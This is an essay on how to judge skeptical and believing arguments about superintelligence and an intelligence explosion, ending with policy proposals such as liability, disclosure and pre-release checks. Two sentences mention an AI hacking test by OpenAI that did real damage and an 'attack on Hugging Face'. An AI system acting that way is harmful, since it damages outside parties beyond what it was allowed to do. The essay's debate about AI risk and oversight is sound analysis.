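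In 2017, Chollet criticized an idea that his opponents actually held. He described a "seed AI," slightly better than humans at solving problems, that begins to design its own successors. Yudkowsky, who coined the term in 1998, agreed that this was more or less what he had meant. But Chollet also accused believers of picturing a "brain in jar" that could grow more intelligent regardless of its surroundings, and Yudkowsky knew of no major technical writer in the field who had claimed that. Chollet was right that the AI of the time was narrow. His main fault is the word "impossibility" in his title, which is stronger than his arguments support. He didn't say what result would change his mind, though he did change his forecasts later.

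Landgrebe and Smith state their claim more clearly than almost anyone. They also say that building such a machine would take a revolution in mathematics. This is an odd condition, because a machine could outperform people in every field without that revolution. They fail the third test because, as Rapaport found, their examples support a weaker claim than the one they make. They fail the last test because they require machines to model complex systems better than people can.

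Newport's title dismisses superintelligence as a fairy tale, but his text is less certain. He writes of superintelligent machines that "we don't even know if they're possible," a position Truzzi would have approved of. He complains that believers avoid the technical details, then says that we are "many, many key technical innovations away" without naming one. A reader replied by pointing to how quickly AI had mastered ARC-AGI-3. Newport wrote the post as a short follow-up to an essay, which excuses some of the missing detail. He also rightly points out that language models are only one kind of AI, and that OpenAI's hacking test did real damage.

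Among believers, Patel (2026) is unusually open about how he reached his view in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away, and he says that three months of rapid progress in mathematics did much to change his mind. He gives a date for superintelligence, but he defines it as AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is a lower bar than far surpassing them. He also answers his critics at length.

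But Patel leaves something out when he answers Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. He replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem (Navier–Stokes) without that ability. Aaronson reports general agreement that the solution built on an approach pioneered by two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so people supplied some of what Patel suggests AI can do without. Patel's claim that AI may be "only a couple of months away" from matching the best AI researchers also goes further than his evidence, which shows that AI is good at well-defined problems.

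Adding up each row to pick a winner would be a mistake, because a clearly stated claim doesn't make up for a conclusion that the argument can't support. Someone who scores well can still be wrong.

### Three hard cases

On March 5, 2004, the crew of a Mexican military aircraft photographed strange lights near Campeche. Local scientists and skeptics quickly explained them as meteor fragments, electrical flares, sparks of plasma or weather balloons. Pigliucci writes that all of these explanations were wrong. The investigator Robert Sheaffer studied the case and found that the crew had seen flames from a group of oil wells. The hasty critics were right to doubt that the crew had seen an alien craft, but their reasoning was bad.

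Yudkowsky points out that an invalid argument for a true conclusion is still a bad argument. This matters in practice because bad reasoning usually implies other conclusions too. Suppose no intelligence explosion ever happens because companies can't build chip factories fast enough. Landgrebe and Smith would be right about the outcome, but anyone who used their reasoning to predict how well machines could converse would have been badly surprised by ChatGPT. We can therefore accept their conclusion about the explosion without trusting their method on other questions.

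In the second case, the reverse of the first, somebody reasons carefully and the forecast still fails. If a careful forecaster gives ten unrelated events a 10 percent chance each, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will happen. The chance that five or more will happen is only about 1 in 600, so if they do, bad luck is an unlikely explanation. That is why the superforecasters' mistake about the Olympiad medal matters less than their habit of underestimating AI.

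How a forecaster responds to new data also matters. Naam's claim about acceleration was reasonable given what was public in September. If he now puts the figures from METR and OpenAI into his model and reports the result, whatever it is, he will be acting as a principled skeptic should. Keeping the old estimate and looking for reasons to ignore the new data would not be principled, even though he was careful earlier.

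The third case is a skeptic who keeps changing position. Suppose Laura says in 2016 that superintelligence is impossible because machines can't do original mathematics. In 2026, after AI has done a good deal of it, she says superintelligence is possible but won't come soon. A few years later she says superintelligence doesn't matter much. Aaronson calls this a "shell game," in which a skeptic says that of course AI can do whatever it has just done, and promises to reconsider when it does something else.

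Laura's first move may be honest learning, since events refuted her reason and she dropped the conclusion that depended on it. To tell, we can check whether she admits that she was wrong and reexamines her other beliefs that rested on the same reason. If she claims that she always meant "not soon," she is retreating. The Deep Dish blogger set a better example in *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*. After hundreds of people responded to the original post, the blogger said they had changed their mind about one part of the argument and become more committed to another.

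It is sometimes fair to change the criterion. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, they were right to give up the criterion, because the program could do almost nothing except play chess. But it would have been dishonest to pretend that they had never held it.

Aaronson's rule is to imagine sending the news of September 2026 back twenty years. He is sure he would have called it the beginning of a singularity, so he thinks he has to call it that now, with "No backsies." This is a good defense against changing the criterion after it has been met, but it relies on his memory of what he would have said, so it is better to write the criterion down in advance. The rule also doesn't fully support his conclusion, because he and his colleagues had described warning signs, which are a reason to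 take the danger seriously but don't establish how fast AI will improve from here.

Laura's second move is harder to defend. Whether superintelligence matters is a different question from when it will arrive, and nothing that happened in mathematics could have shown that it is unimportant, so she needs a new argument. Some skeptics have one, but it doesn't support her conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and say that calling it normal is not meant to understate its impact, so someone who accepts their view should expect AI to matter a great deal.

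### How much reasoned doubt can achieve

Williams thinks that even responsible skepticism has limits. He knows of no conclusive argument for it, so skeptics have to allow that the believers may be right. The believers have no conclusive argument either, but a skeptic who is wrong may leave a society unprepared for the largest change in its history, and Williams thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. His point rules out a probability of zero, but it doesn't establish whether the right figure is 1 percent or 30.

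The other limit is that the best skeptical arguments dispute the speed and scale of AI progress but not its direction. Deep Dish does dispute the direction. It calls superintelligence "an incoherent concept," and if that were true, AI would have nothing to head toward. But this objection fails for the same reason as Kelly's, so Williams seems to be right about which arguments are strongest.

However, skeptics may not concede much by agreeing that AI will keep improving, since almost everybody expects that. If they are right about how fast it will improve, that still matters. Schools, courts and parliaments have coped with a century of technological progress spread over a century, but the same progress in ten years might overwhelm them.

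Noah Smith doubts that an intelligence explosion is as important as it looks. In his introduction to Naam's post, he was agnostic about whether one would happen, because Naam's case rests on many assumptions. But he thought AI would probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects even without one. "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike," he wrote, whatever happens in 2027. In November, he questioned whether people who worry about AI safety should spend so much time on the explosion.

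Some arithmetic supports him. If a measure of AI ability doubles every year at a steady rate, with no intelligence explosion, it will be more than 16,000 times higher in 2040 than in 2026. The doubling might stop, or the measure might not correspond to anything people care about, but a skeptic has to argue for one of these to get from "no explosion" to "no superintelligence."

### What a skeptic should accept in policy

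A recent conversation shows that a disagreement about probabilities can matter little for some decisions and a lot for others. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*. Erdil puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent. They agreed that the world needs a serious plan for superintelligence and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if it may need a treaty later. They disagreed about pausing AI development now, which Erdil thinks is premature.

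A principled skeptic can accept many of the believers' proposals while rejecting the most expensive ones, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a precaution helps only if an explosion happens, and that at a probability of 50 percent its expected benefit is ten times its cost. At 15 percent the benefit is still three times the cost, so Erdil and Kokotajlo should both want it. Drafting a plan is probably like that, because it costs little. For another precaution, perhaps a pause, the expected benefit at 50 percent might be only twice the cost. At 15 percent it would fall to 0.6 times the cost, so Kokotajlo should support the precaution and Erdil should oppose it.

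Some policies don't depend on an intelligence explosion. The software entrepreneur Mathias Biilmann (2026), in *Natural pacing through human accountability*, finds it unlikely that the world will go from safety to extermination without smaller accidents first. But he thinks it naive to ignore the fears of people who build AI, and disingenuous to call those fears a "psy-op." He would hold companies responsible for the harm their systems do, which would slow companies down where they are careless. If employees of his own company attacked a competitor, even by accident, he would expect serious legal consequences, and he sees no reason to treat OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face differently.

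A skeptic can support this without believing anything about superintelligence, and Newport, who wants the government to intervene against the leading companies, presumably would. But legal responsibility works best when a company can pay for the damage it causes. A company worth $1 trillion can't compensate the world for a $10 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent that disaster. Anyone who thinks such a disaster has even a modest probability therefore has reason to want some checks before a company trains or releases a powerful system, as well as penalties afterwards.

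Skeptics should also support disclosure. Naam says we need better data, and Ord's proposal that companies report their generation times would supply some. Reporting is a small burden compared with a pause. If the skeptics are right, the figures would support their view, so a skeptic who opposes disclosure should explain why.

Expecting slow progress makes slower projects worthwhile. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. A five-year program to train government inspectors would finish too late if Kokotajlo is right, but in good time if Erdil is. A government that takes both forecasts seriously would start the program now and also prepare measures it could use within months.
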